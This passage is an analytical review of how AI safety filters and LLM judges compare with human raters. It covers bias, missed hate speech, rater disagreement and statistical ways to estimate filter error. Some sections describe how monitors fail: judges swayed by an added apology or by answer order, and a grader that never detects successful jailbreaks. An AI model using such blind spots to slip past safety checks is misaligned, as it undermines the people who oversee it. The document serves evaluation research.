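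Whether it is *over*-flagging depends on what the sentences contain, and the published human verdicts are not broken down by group. The last row of the table suggests that content explains part of the gap. The list matches only sexual terms, so its higher rates for sentences about women and transgender people mean that those sentences contained more of these terms. Many may come from pornography or escort advertisements, which a guardrail with a policy against sexual content should flag whoever they are about. However, such lists can also match harmless identity terms, and if this one does, it has the same bias as the guardrails.

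Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans and 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europeans. The sexual-vocabulary list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans. The rates for Central Americans are so high that the main reason is probably what the sentences say.

A better test is to change only the group named in a sentence. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) did this with five commercial moderation services, using 34 pairs of neutral terms and about 35,000 pairs of sentences. Replacing a majority term with one for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service. The average increase for "gay" was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for women and Black people had only small effects, and terms for Latin Americans usually scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people.

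These are different systems from the ones in the audit, so the results may not apply to those. The results support the view that some filters react to the mere mention of sexual minorities, but not the idea that mentioning Latin America is enough to trigger a filter.

### Hate speech, blatant and implied

Hartmann and colleagues also ran the five services on four datasets of hateful and harmless text between March and July 2024. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments, and HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. The other two, SBIC and ToxiGen, focus on implicit hate speech, which demeans a group through stereotypes or insinuation without slurs. ToxiGen's texts are partly machine-generated. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

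| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

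One of OpenAI's ToxiGen figures looks wrong. The reported error rates would give an accuracy of about 81% on a balanced dataset, but the paper reports 70.3%. An accuracy of 70.3% would require a miss rate of about 54%, close to Amazon's, so OpenAI's apparent lead on implicit hate may be an error in the paper.

The services matched human judgement most closely on Civil Comments, where Amazon's was right 92% of the time and Perspective 88%. Perspective may have had an advantage, because its developer, Jigsaw, also published that dataset. On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the posts that annotators considered harmless.

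Two members of the team read a sample of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen, together with an analysis of which words had influenced each score. Many false positives were neutral or descriptive sentences that mentioned a minority group. Others quoted hateful language to reject it, or were written by people using a slur for their own group. On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless. A classifier could learn to associate mentions of minority groups with hate speech from its training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral terms for minority groups were labelled as hate speech.

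Implicit hate was the most common type of missed text for most of the services. Some missed texts contained words such as "lucky" or "brave", which lowered the score, and others contained an unfamiliar name for the target.

Part of the problem is where the threshold is set. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

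People don't always agree with the reference labels either. The two researchers thought 2% to 13% of the false positives, depending on the service, were hateful, and 7% to 12% of the misses were not hateful. They were unsure about another 9% to 18% of cases, sometimes because they couldn't tell why the service had failed. The main comparison on Civil Comments and ToxiGen used only texts on which all annotators agreed. The services would probably match human judgement less well on the texts the team left out.

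### How much harm open guardrails miss

The benchmark of 14 open filters by Harsh and colleagues gives the impression that filters let most harmful text through. ShieldGemma missed 55% of the unsafe texts, Llama Guard 4 missed 67%, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%, and MetaHateBERT, a small hate speech classifier, missed 84%.

However, most of the reference labels in this benchmark are Perspective scores. Human annotators labelled only 11,553 of the texts, which come from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built with more than 70 crowdworkers. Separating the two sources changes the results considerably. The last column shows the share of texts scored as safe by Perspective that each filter flagged, calculated from the filter's published precision and recall.

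| Guardrail | Caught, labelled unsafe by people | Caught, scored unsafe by Perspective | Flagged, scored safe by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 95% | 80% | 46% |
| MD-Judge v0.2 | 94% | 62% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 93% | 67% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 86% | 62% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 65% | 38% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 63% | 22% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 36% | 20% | 7% |

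Every filter in the table did better on the texts that people had labelled. Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as large a share of them as of the other texts. Many of the other texts are insults and profanity, which Perspective is designed to detect and Llama Guard's list of harms doesn't cover. Harsh and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard relies on keywords, because it caught about 81% of violent and suicide-related texts but few threats and little harassment. But a keyword-based filter ought to do well on profanity, and Llama Guard caught only 12% of it. The scope of its policy is a simpler explanation, although it doesn't explain what gpt-oss-safeguard missed, because that filter received policies written for the benchmark's own categories.

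The high figures in the first column are weaker evidence of agreement with people than they seem. All the human-labelled texts are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. The filters also rank in almost the same order in the first and last columns, so those that caught more harmful text generally also flagged more text that Perspective rated safe. (The paper's confusion matrices give higher figures for the last column in most cases, but nearly the same order.) Without texts that people labelled safe, the benchmark can't separate good judgement from a general tendency to flag text.

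The labels also cover more text than the filters were tested on. The crowdworkers judged each question together with a model's answer, but Harsh and colleagues say they tested only prompts. A harmless question with a dangerous answer would therefore be labelled unsafe, and a filter that passed the question would be marked wrong. The Perspective labels have a similar problem because they average the scores of a prompt and its continuation.

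BeaverTails also included an early comparison of human and automated raters. In 2023, Ji and colleagues put 140 harmful questions to each of four models. Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and a specially trained moderation model then labelled the answers. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers more than the moderation model did. The raters disagreed more about the two models that gave more unsafe answers, as one would expect, because raw agreement can easily be high when nearly every answer is safe.

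### Choosing the safer of two answers

LLM judges have a different task when developers use them to compare models. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of answers, each pair from two models given the same prompt. The judge had to pick the safer answer or call a tie. For most topics, three trained annotators made the same choice and the majority decided. Two specialists from the safety company ActiveFence labelled the pairs about child sexual abuse material, and the more senior one settled any disagreement.

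| Topic | Pairs | Judges' agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 1,152 | 66% to 78% |
| Toxicity | 428 | 64% to 70% |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 47% to 73% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 50% to 61% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 47% to 59% |
| All topics | 2,303 | 62% to 71% |

These percentages are not comparable with the raw agreement between guardrails, because a judge choosing at random among the three options would match the human answer only a third of the time. The range for all topics also depends on the mix of topics, because half the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, the topic on which most judges did best. Llama 3 70B agreed with people on 71% of all pairs, but its average would be 65% if every topic counted equally.

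Some of the disagreement may come from differences in their instructions. The judges had to choose "tie" whenever two answers were equally safe. The annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written or more helpful answer then, and to choose "tie" only if the answers were very similar. A judge that followed its instructions would therefore sometimes have been marked wrong. The annotators also received training and a detailed definition of safety that the judges did not have.

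Ambiguous cases can't explain the whole gap, at least for child sexual abuse material. The two specialists agreed with each other on 97% of those pairs, while the best judge matched their decision on 78%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested whether an apology alone could sway a judge, by pairing answers with copies that differed only in an added opening apology. A judge should rate both versions as equally safe, since any harmful instructions are still there. GPT-4 Turbo, however, preferred the apologetic version more often than the original by 97 percentage points, while Command R preferred the original by 49 points. Real refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge that responds to the apology would agree with people on many ordinary pairs without assessing the danger.

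The bias was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. In those comparisons, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the order of the two answers could shift the result by up to 29 points. Some judges also contradicted themselves. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices when it repeated the same task at the setting meant to make its output repeatable.

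The judge that agrees most with people isn't necessarily the hardest to mislead. Command R Plus had one of the two lowest agreement rates, 62%, but correctly rated almost every doctored pair as a tie. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because they had opposite biases, reached 70% agreement and was less sensitive to such changes than most single judges. Apologies and the order of the answers still affected the panel's decisions.

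### Is self-harm easy or hard to recognise?

Self-harm is among the hardest topics in *Safer or Luckier?*, where no single judge reached 60% agreement, but it is the easiest of eight topics in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. The 14 filters tested there caught 78% of the texts about suicide and self-harm on average, and MD-Judge caught 99%.

The benchmark has only 173 such texts and the comparison only 108 pairs, so a judge's 59% has a margin of error of about nine points. A better explanation is that the tasks differ. A guardrail can succeed in the benchmark by recognising the subject, and because every human-labelled text there is unsafe, flagging any mention of suicide is never counted as an error. Recognising the subject doesn't help a judge choose between two answers, because both are about it. Suppose a user mentions wanting to hurt themselves, and one answer is a short refusal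 while the other is sympathetic and asks questions. Deciding which is safer requires a view on how to treat a person in distress.

On the other topics too, filters match human judgement fairly well when the subject or wording makes the harm obvious, as in violent requests or openly abusive comments. They do worse when the answer depends on what the writer means, such as whether a slur is an attack or a joke between friends.

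### Blocking too much or passing too much

Stranisci and colleagues describe filters that remove far more than people would, while Harsh and colleagues describe filters that miss most of the danger. Differences between the samples explain much of this conflict. The students wanted to remove only a small share of their 500 sentences, so the filters had many chances to remove too much and few to miss something. In the benchmark, 55% of the texts are unsafe, which gives filters more chances to miss them.

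The same filter can seem too strict on one set of posts and too lenient on another. With Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4 flagged nearly three times as many of the random posts as people judged unsafe, but it missed at least a third of the unsafe posts among those that Bluesky had labelled.

But the balance between the two errors also depends on the filter and the kind of text. Hartmann and colleagues calculate error rates separately for harmless and hateful texts, so the rates don't depend on how many of each a dataset contains. On all four datasets, the share of harmless texts that Google's service flagged was larger than the share of hateful texts it missed. The same was true of the other four services on HateXplain's explicit posts, but on both datasets of implicit hate, the share they missed was larger. If these four services lowered their thresholds to catch more implicit hate, they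 would therefore wrongly flag even more harmless posts like those in HateXplain, where they already flagged at least two in five.

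## Whose judgement is the standard when people disagree?

To score a filter, researchers have to decide whose judgement counts as correct. Most safety datasets have three to five opinions on each text, which is enough to produce a label but not to show how divided people are. DICES, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2023, has about a hundred opinions on each of 350 conversations.

### A hundred opinions on each conversation

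*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. In the larger of its two sets, people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the smaller set, 123 people in the United States all rated the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't be due to the groups having rated different conversations. The researchers discarded 19 of these raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men, with 13 to 25 people in each of five racial or ethnic groups.

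The raters judged only the chatbot's last response. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" marked the response as unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

Individual raters agreed with one another rather weakly. In *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), the median rater's verdicts had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of all 112 raters. With so many raters, the correlation between two individuals is roughly the square of that figure, or 0.26. If the two have similar flag rates, their kappa is also about 0.26. However, the average ratings of two random halves of the pool had a correlation of 0.95, so two large groups from the same pool give nearly the same average ratings.

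Safety ratings vary partly by demographic group. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of DICES in which white men were more likely than others to rate a conversation safe, though they note that men and women as a whole rarely disagreed. Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement within each racial group and found that the result depended on the statistic. Latine raters agreed most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, while white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. This is probably because a group that mostly answers "safe" has high raw agreement whether or not its members flag the same conversations.

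The widest gap in the dataset is between the public raters and the experts. Google's trust and safety specialists, who write the guidelines for raters, also labelled all 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label. The expert label differed from the public raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts were usually stricter. They labelled 30% of all conversations unsafe when the public majority said safe, and the reverse happened for 4%.

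### Do filters agree with people better than people do?

When people disagree this much, no filter can agree with all of them. Some researchers therefore test whether their filter or LLM judge agrees with people as much as people agree with each other, and report that it does. But a filter can achieve this just by following the majority.

Suppose 70% of people call a text unsafe. A filter that flags it agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree if both call it unsafe (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) or both call it safe (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), so they agree only 58% of the time. In general, if a share p of people is in the majority, the filter's lead is

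p − (p² + (1 − p)²) = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

The lead is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when they split 75 to 25.

A filter can agree with people as often as they agree with each other without always siding with the majority. Suppose people divide 70 to 30 on every text in a set. A filter that sided with the minority on 30% of the texts would agree with a randomly chosen person 58% of the time, the same rate as between two randomly chosen people. Matching the agreement between people therefore means only that the filter sides with the majority about as often as a randomly chosen person does.

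The best-known filter for which researchers have made this claim is Llama Guard 3. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, used it to score their experiments and checked it against human judgement on 1,000 responses from ten models. Five members of the team labelled the responses as safe, unsafe or uncertain, three to each response. Excluding the uncertain labels, Llama Guard agreed with the five annotators 77.67% of the time on average, which the paper calls "even higher than among human raters themselves" (75.48%).

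The two percentages appear to measure different things. The first compares the filter with one person at a time. The paper describes the second as the agreement rate between the three annotators of each response. This suggests that all three had to agree, which happens less often than agreement between two people.

The appendix gives counts that allow a fairer comparison. All three annotators chose the same label for 726 responses, two of the three did for 247, and all three differed on 27. Each unanimous response has three agreeing pairs of annotators and each two-to-one split has one, so pairwise agreement is (3 × 726 + 247) / 3,000, or 80.8%. Leaving out the uncertain labels, as the researchers did for Llama Guard, raises it to 88% (2,407 of 2,736 pairs). The annotators agreed with one another about ten percentage points more than Llama Guard agreed with them. A filter that always matched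 the majority label would have reached about 94% agreement with them.

These annotators were colleagues working from the same decision tree, so they probably agreed more than strangers would. That gave Llama Guard a higher standard to meet, but the published claim still doesn't hold.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) calculated agreement the same way for people and LLM judges. Three people and two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored 80 samples of model reasoning and final responses from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles. A score of 4 or more counted as unsafe. The table gives the average kappa across pairs of raters.

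| Text | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.717 |
| Final response | 0.683 | 0.741 | 0.748 |

Even with the same formula, the comparison slightly favours the judges. One erratic annotator is in two of the three pairs of people, but in only a third of the judge-person pairs. Suppose two of the people and both judges all have a kappa of 0.8 with one another, and the third person has a kappa of 0.6 with everyone else. The average is then 0.67 between people and 0.73 between judges and people, close to the published figures for responses, although the judges are no better than the two reliable people. There are also only 80 samples, and the 20 scores for each sample are not independent of one another.

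An earlier version of the claim comes from Movva and colleagues, who compared five language models with the DICES raters. GPT-4's safe/unsafe verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the average rating, higher than the median rater's 0.51 and better than about four in five individual raters. The average of three random raters did better, at 0.72. GPT-4 reached 0.59 only when prompted to analyse the conversation first, and scored 0.47 otherwise. Three of the ten combinations of model and prompt beat the median rater.

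GPT-4's remaining disagreements with the majority of raters were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation. It passed 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot gave harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It flagged 21 that most raters called safe, and 15 involved stereotypes or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. So a judge can agree with the raters as a group more closely than most individual raters do and still apply a different standard on particular subjects.

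A fairer way to compare filters with people would be to hold out one person at a time and score both that person and the filter against the majority of the others.

### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Two people may label a text differently because one misread the task, because the rule is unclear, or because they disagree about what is harmful. Better training would fix the misreading and a clearer policy would fix the unclear rule, but neither would make people share values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to separate these causes using only the labels.

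Oesterling and colleagues first used five language models from the GPT-4o and Qwen families as annotators. On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. The researchers reason that people disagree more than models do, and that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if other people relabelled the dataset. This is a guess about people based on models, some quite small, and on one category of harm.

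Their method approximates each annotator's private rules in four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in the dataset that matter for safety. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. A program marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average.
3. For each annotator, another program fits a simple model that predicts the labels from the concepts. In one version the model is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and a text counts as unsafe if it satisfies any of them. Otherwise it counts as safe.
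4. The researchers compare two annotators by looking for rules that appear in one list and not in the other.

To test this, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The method recovered this difference, finding distinctive rules about drugs only for the first copy and about weapons only for the second. Real annotators are harder to model. The rule lists predicted the language models' labels with 71% to 83% accuracy on the BeaverTails texts. Their error rate is therefore about as large as the disagreement they are meant to explain, and a rule that appears in only one list may be an accident of the fitting.

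Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, adding concepts such as "model: changing the subject". They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels and found that some people flagged a conversation because the *user* had said something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's response. The researchers count this as a mistake. Others flagged responses that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others flagged follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute both to an unclear policy, since the instructions didn't specify whether such responses were acceptable.

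The researchers cite differences between groups of raters as evidence that people hold different values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called that unsafe, while raters with no more than a high-school education called it safe.

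The labels alone can't confirm these explanations. Someone who flags a gentle reply to a flat-earther may value truth more highly, or may have read the question about misinformation as covering the whole conversation. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree on but not why, and that unclear rules and different values are often hard to tell apart. They also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had discarded, so some apparent misunderstandings may be careless work. All three patterns concern people who were stricter than the experts, but the majority was more lenient than the experts far more often than it was stricter.

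### What counts as the right verdict?

Researchers can take the majority label as correct, ask trained experts to apply a written policy, or keep the whole distribution of ratings. This choice can determine whether a filter's decision counts as an error. For example, if 40% of people and the experts consider a conversation unsafe, a filter that flags it is wrong by the majority label but right by the experts' label.

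| Standard | Reference for this conversation | Result for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Safe | False positive |
| Experts applying a policy | Unsafe | Correct |
| Distribution of ratings | 40% unsafe | Agrees with 40% of people, when the best possible verdict agrees with 60% |

On DICES as a whole, a filter that always matched the crowd's majority would be 100% accurate by the first standard and 66% accurate by the second.

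### The majority label

A filter must either block a text or allow it, and the majority label gives one clear answer for each text. Voting also removes much of the individual error, as the high correlation between the two halves of the DICES pool shows. If a filter serves the general public, following the majority of the public is easier to defend than following a few specialists.

Researchers who use the majority vote as the standard often report high agreement. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, compared GPT-4o with the majority votes of 35 annotators. Agreement was 93.89% on how severe the harm in a test item was, and averaged 92.35% on labels for the responses. These figures can't be compared with agreement between individuals, because a majority vote leaves out the dissenting labels.

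The majority of a small panel can also differ from the majority of the public. If 70% of people consider a text unsafe, most of a panel of three randomly chosen annotators will label it safe 22% of the time. If 60% consider it unsafe, this will happen 35% of the time. A filter that matched majority public opinion would be marked wrong in those cases. With only two annotators, as in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, a disagreement leaves no majority.

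Even on a large panel, the majority view depends on who the members are. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had rules for conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding those rules to the majority's, so that a text counts as unsafe if any group objects to it. This would protect small groups whose members are the usual targets of abuse. But it would also add noise, because if 45% of everybody considers a text unsafe, a random group of 15 people will have an "unsafe" majority about a third of the time, even if the group's values are no different from everyone else's.

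### A written policy applied by experts

A company usually deploys a filter to enforce rules, and public opinion is not evidence of whether a text breaks them. It usually takes a specialist to tell whether a chemistry answer would really help someone make a weapon. Written rules also give users something to appeal to when a filter blocks their message. Scoring is straightforward when expert labels are the standard, because any departure from them is an error, no matter how many people would have agreed with the filter.

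Expert labels measure compliance with one organisation's view of safety. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares over 100 crowd raters with trust and safety experts on 350 conversations, and argues against treating the experts' labels as ground truth. It traces the disagreements to the structure and content of the conversation and to the raters' reasons, and proposes using the crowd's disagreement rather than removing it.

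A shared policy doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators followed guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's instructions, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised it only to 0.67, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that many of the differences are borderline cases.

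The expert also has to work independently of the systems under test. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests LLM judges on conversations with AI companions. One trained annotator assigned the initial labels, which agreed with the combined predictions of six language models at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels with access to those predictions. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it also brought the labels closer to the models' predictions, so a judge's score partly reflects its agreement with other models.

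### The whole distribution of ratings

A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people consider a text unsafe. Keeping the full distribution of judgements preserves that difference and lets whoever runs the filter decide how much objection is enough to block a text. A children's app might block anything that at least 10% of people consider unsafe, while a forum for novelists might set the threshold at 80%. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that there is no clear ground truth for what a language model should do. If so, using a single label overstates how certain the annotators were.

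Under this standard, a wrong verdict counts as a larger error when people are more united. If a filter passes a text that 52% of people consider unsafe, it agrees with 48% of them instead of 52%, a loss of 4 percentage points. If it passes a text that 95% consider unsafe, the loss is 90 points. When a filter returns a score, researchers can measure its error by subtracting the share of people who called the text unsafe and squaring the result. If that share is 0.7, a score of 0.7 has no error and a score of 0.1 has an error of 0.36. However, most filters' scores are meant to express confidence that a text breaks a policy, so researchers would need to recalibrate them for a fair comparison.

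The main drawback is the cost of collecting enough ratings. Three annotators can produce only four possible shares (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), and even with the 104 raters in DICES, a share of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Language models are not yet a proven substitute for human raters. In a 2024 test, Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had rated a conversation as more unsafe, and its answers barely correlated with the real differences. Newer models might do better.

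A distribution of ratings also counts careless answers and misread instructions as opinions, so researchers have to screen the raters first. It can't show whether a filter enforces its policy, and expert labels are a better test of that. A company could use expert labels to check the filter against its rules, and then use the distribution to find where users disagree with those rules about what is harmful.

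## What do agreement and disagreement show about reliability?

In everyday speech, a reliable filter is one that is usually right. In measurement theory, a filter is reliable if it gives the same text the same verdict every time, and *valid* if that verdict is right. Agreement statistics measure reliability. How much they show about validity depends on how often filters are wrong about the same texts.

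A classifier can give consistent results and still fail to detect successful jailbreaks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade 900 answers that Google's Gemma 3 12B gave to jailbreak prompts. The graders labelled each answer a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the answers, but it never used the compliance label, which Gemini gave to 128 answers. A developer relying on Llama would have concluded that no jailbreak had worked, yet people who labelled a sample found even more compliance than Gemini did. Agreement was high because Gemini classed 71.6% of the answers as refusals, and Llama usually did too. When Bin Safi repeated the grading with random variation switched on, Llama's count of compliant answers changed by at most three.

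### A floor under error, but no ceiling

Suppose two filters label the same texts safe or unsafe, and each text has one correct verdict. Filter A is wrong on a share e_A of the texts, filter B is wrong on a share e_B, and both are wrong on a share s. There are only two possible verdicts, so the filters agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. A is wrong alone on e_A − s of the texts and B on e_B − s, which gives

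disagreement = e_A + e_B − 2s

or, rearranged,

average error = disagreement / 2 + s

When two filters disagree about a text, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 8% of texts, their average error rate is therefore at least 4%, even if we don't know which verdicts are correct. If they are also both wrong on another 10% of texts, their average error rate is 14%. We can't tell from the verdicts alone how many texts both filters get wrong, and in principle it could be as many as 92%. High agreement therefore doesn't show that filters are reliable, since two copies of the same bad filter would agree on every text.

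Classifiers' actual error can be much higher than the minimum implied by their disagreement. Gomez and colleagues trained classifiers with different random seeds and found an average disagreement of 8.3%, which implies an average error of at least about 4%. But the published reference model was wrong on 32% to 42% of the texts in three of the four datasets. Unless the retrained models were far more accurate than that, they shared most of their errors.

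The same reasoning applies to two runs of one system. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the same task, so its average error over the two runs was at least 2.85%. (Those judges had three options, so two wrong answers could differ and the equation is no longer exact. The floor of half the disagreement still holds.)

When three filters split two to one on a text, at least one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least a third of the share of texts on which they split. The published kappas and flag rates suggest that Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma split on roughly a fifth of the 6,920 answers in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark. Their average error rate across the whole benchmark was therefore at least 6% or 7%, whichever single standard they are judged by.

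Labels can be consistent and still wrong, but some researchers treat consistency as if it limited error. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which uses three models' votes to label data for a guardrail, claims that "consistency guarantees the reliability of annotation labels". That is nearly true by definition if reliability means getting the same label again, but not if it means that the labels are correct.

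Estimating s, the share of texts that both filters get wrong, requires someone to label texts on which the filters *agree*. Researchers often review only the disagreements, which shows which filter was wrong in each case but misses every shared error. Suppose two filters agree on 92% of texts, and a person checks a random 200 of those and finds both filters wrong on 10. Then s is about 4.6% and the filters' average error rate is about 8.6%, whereas counting only the disagreements would give 4%.

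### Estimating error without reference labels

Comparing the verdicts of three filters can reveal each filter's error rate without reference labels, under two assumptions. The filters' errors must be independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. Each filter must also be as likely to be wrong on harmful texts as on harmless ones.

Independence means that A and B are both wrong on e_A × e_B of the texts. Putting this in place of s and simplifying gives

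2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B)

Each pair of filters supplies one such equation, so there are three equations for three unknown error rates. Suppose A and B agree on 90% of texts, A and C on 86%, and B and C on 82%. The left-hand sides are 0.80, 0.72 and 0.64. Multiplying A's two equations and dividing by the one without A leaves

(1 − 2e_A)² = 0.80 × 0.72 / 0.64 = 0.90

So 1 − 2e_A is about 0.949 and A's error is about 2.6%. The other equations then give 7.8% for B and 12.1% for C. The negative square root would fit too, with errors of 97.4%, 92.2% and 87.9%, so we also have to assume the filters are right more often than wrong.

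The assumption about direction rarely holds for guardrails. The ensemble of evaluators chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, because its developers chose to keep the share of missed hazards low. Dedicated guardrails often err in the opposite direction. In tests by Kang and colleagues, they were consistently better at avoiding false flags than at catching violations. When several filters err in the same direction, their errors concentrate on the same kind of text, and the formula underestimates their error rates. For example, three filters might each miss half of all harmful texts and flag 2% of harmless ones, with no other connection between their errors. If a tenth of the texts are harmful, each filter is wrong on 6.8% of texts, but the formula gives 4.5%.

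The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that avoids this problem. It estimates each filter's error rates separately for harmful and harmless texts. The method starts from a guess at the correct labels, typically the majority verdict, and calculates each filter's two error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each text is to be harmful, giving more weight to the filters that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes the approach as estimating the annotators' reliability from their disagreement.

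This is possible with three filters because their verdicts can combine in eight ways. The shares of texts with each combination add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns: the share of harmful texts and two error rates for each filter. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. Their method requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, which is unlikely for a safety filter. Amazon's moderation service, for example, missed 8% of hateful texts in one of Hartmann and colleagues' datasets and 52% in another.

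In their basic form, both methods assume that the filters' errors are related only through whether a text is harmful. Suppose filters A, B and C from the earlier example all get one kind of text wrong, and that kind makes up 10% of the sample. The table shows that their error rates can be much higher than before while their pairwise agreement is exactly the same.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
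| Error estimated from agreement | 2.6% | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Actual error with the blind spot | 12.5% | 18.0% | 22.2% |

Here the formula still ranks the filters correctly, but it can get the ranking wrong when only two of them share errors. Suppose A and B are each wrong on 15% of texts and both are wrong on 12%, while C makes independent errors on 5%. A and B then agree on 94% of texts, and C agrees with each of them on 81.5%. The formula puts A's and B's error rates at 3.1% and C's at 16.4%, so the most accurate filter looks by far the worst. With only three filters, the formula needs all three agreement rates to estimate the error rates, which leaves none for testing whether the errors are independent.

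Estimated from the approximate agreement rates among the three guardrails in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark, the error rates would be 4% for Llama Guard 3, 6% for WildGuard and 11% for ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 3 has the lowest estimate because it agrees most with the other two. But in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 on six of seven English benchmarks with labelled responses. The report used different texts and a different measure, so its results don't prove the estimates wrong, but they are a reason not to use such estimates to choose a filter.

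### Where the training labels come from

Developers more often use existing models to label their data than ask their own annotators to label their own examples. Some of those models also labelled the data for competing filters, which makes it harder to believe that the filters are independent.

NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, used to train the guardrail Llama3.1-AegisGuard, has an especially direct link to another filter, WildGuard. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how human annotators labelled whole conversations. If they labelled a conversation safe, its response was also labelled safe. If they labelled it unsafe, the problem might be only in the user's prompt, so three language models voted on whether the response was unsafe too. The researchers chose these models, and the prompts for them, by how well the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's. Licensing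 restrictions kept them from using WildGuard itself, according to a footnote.

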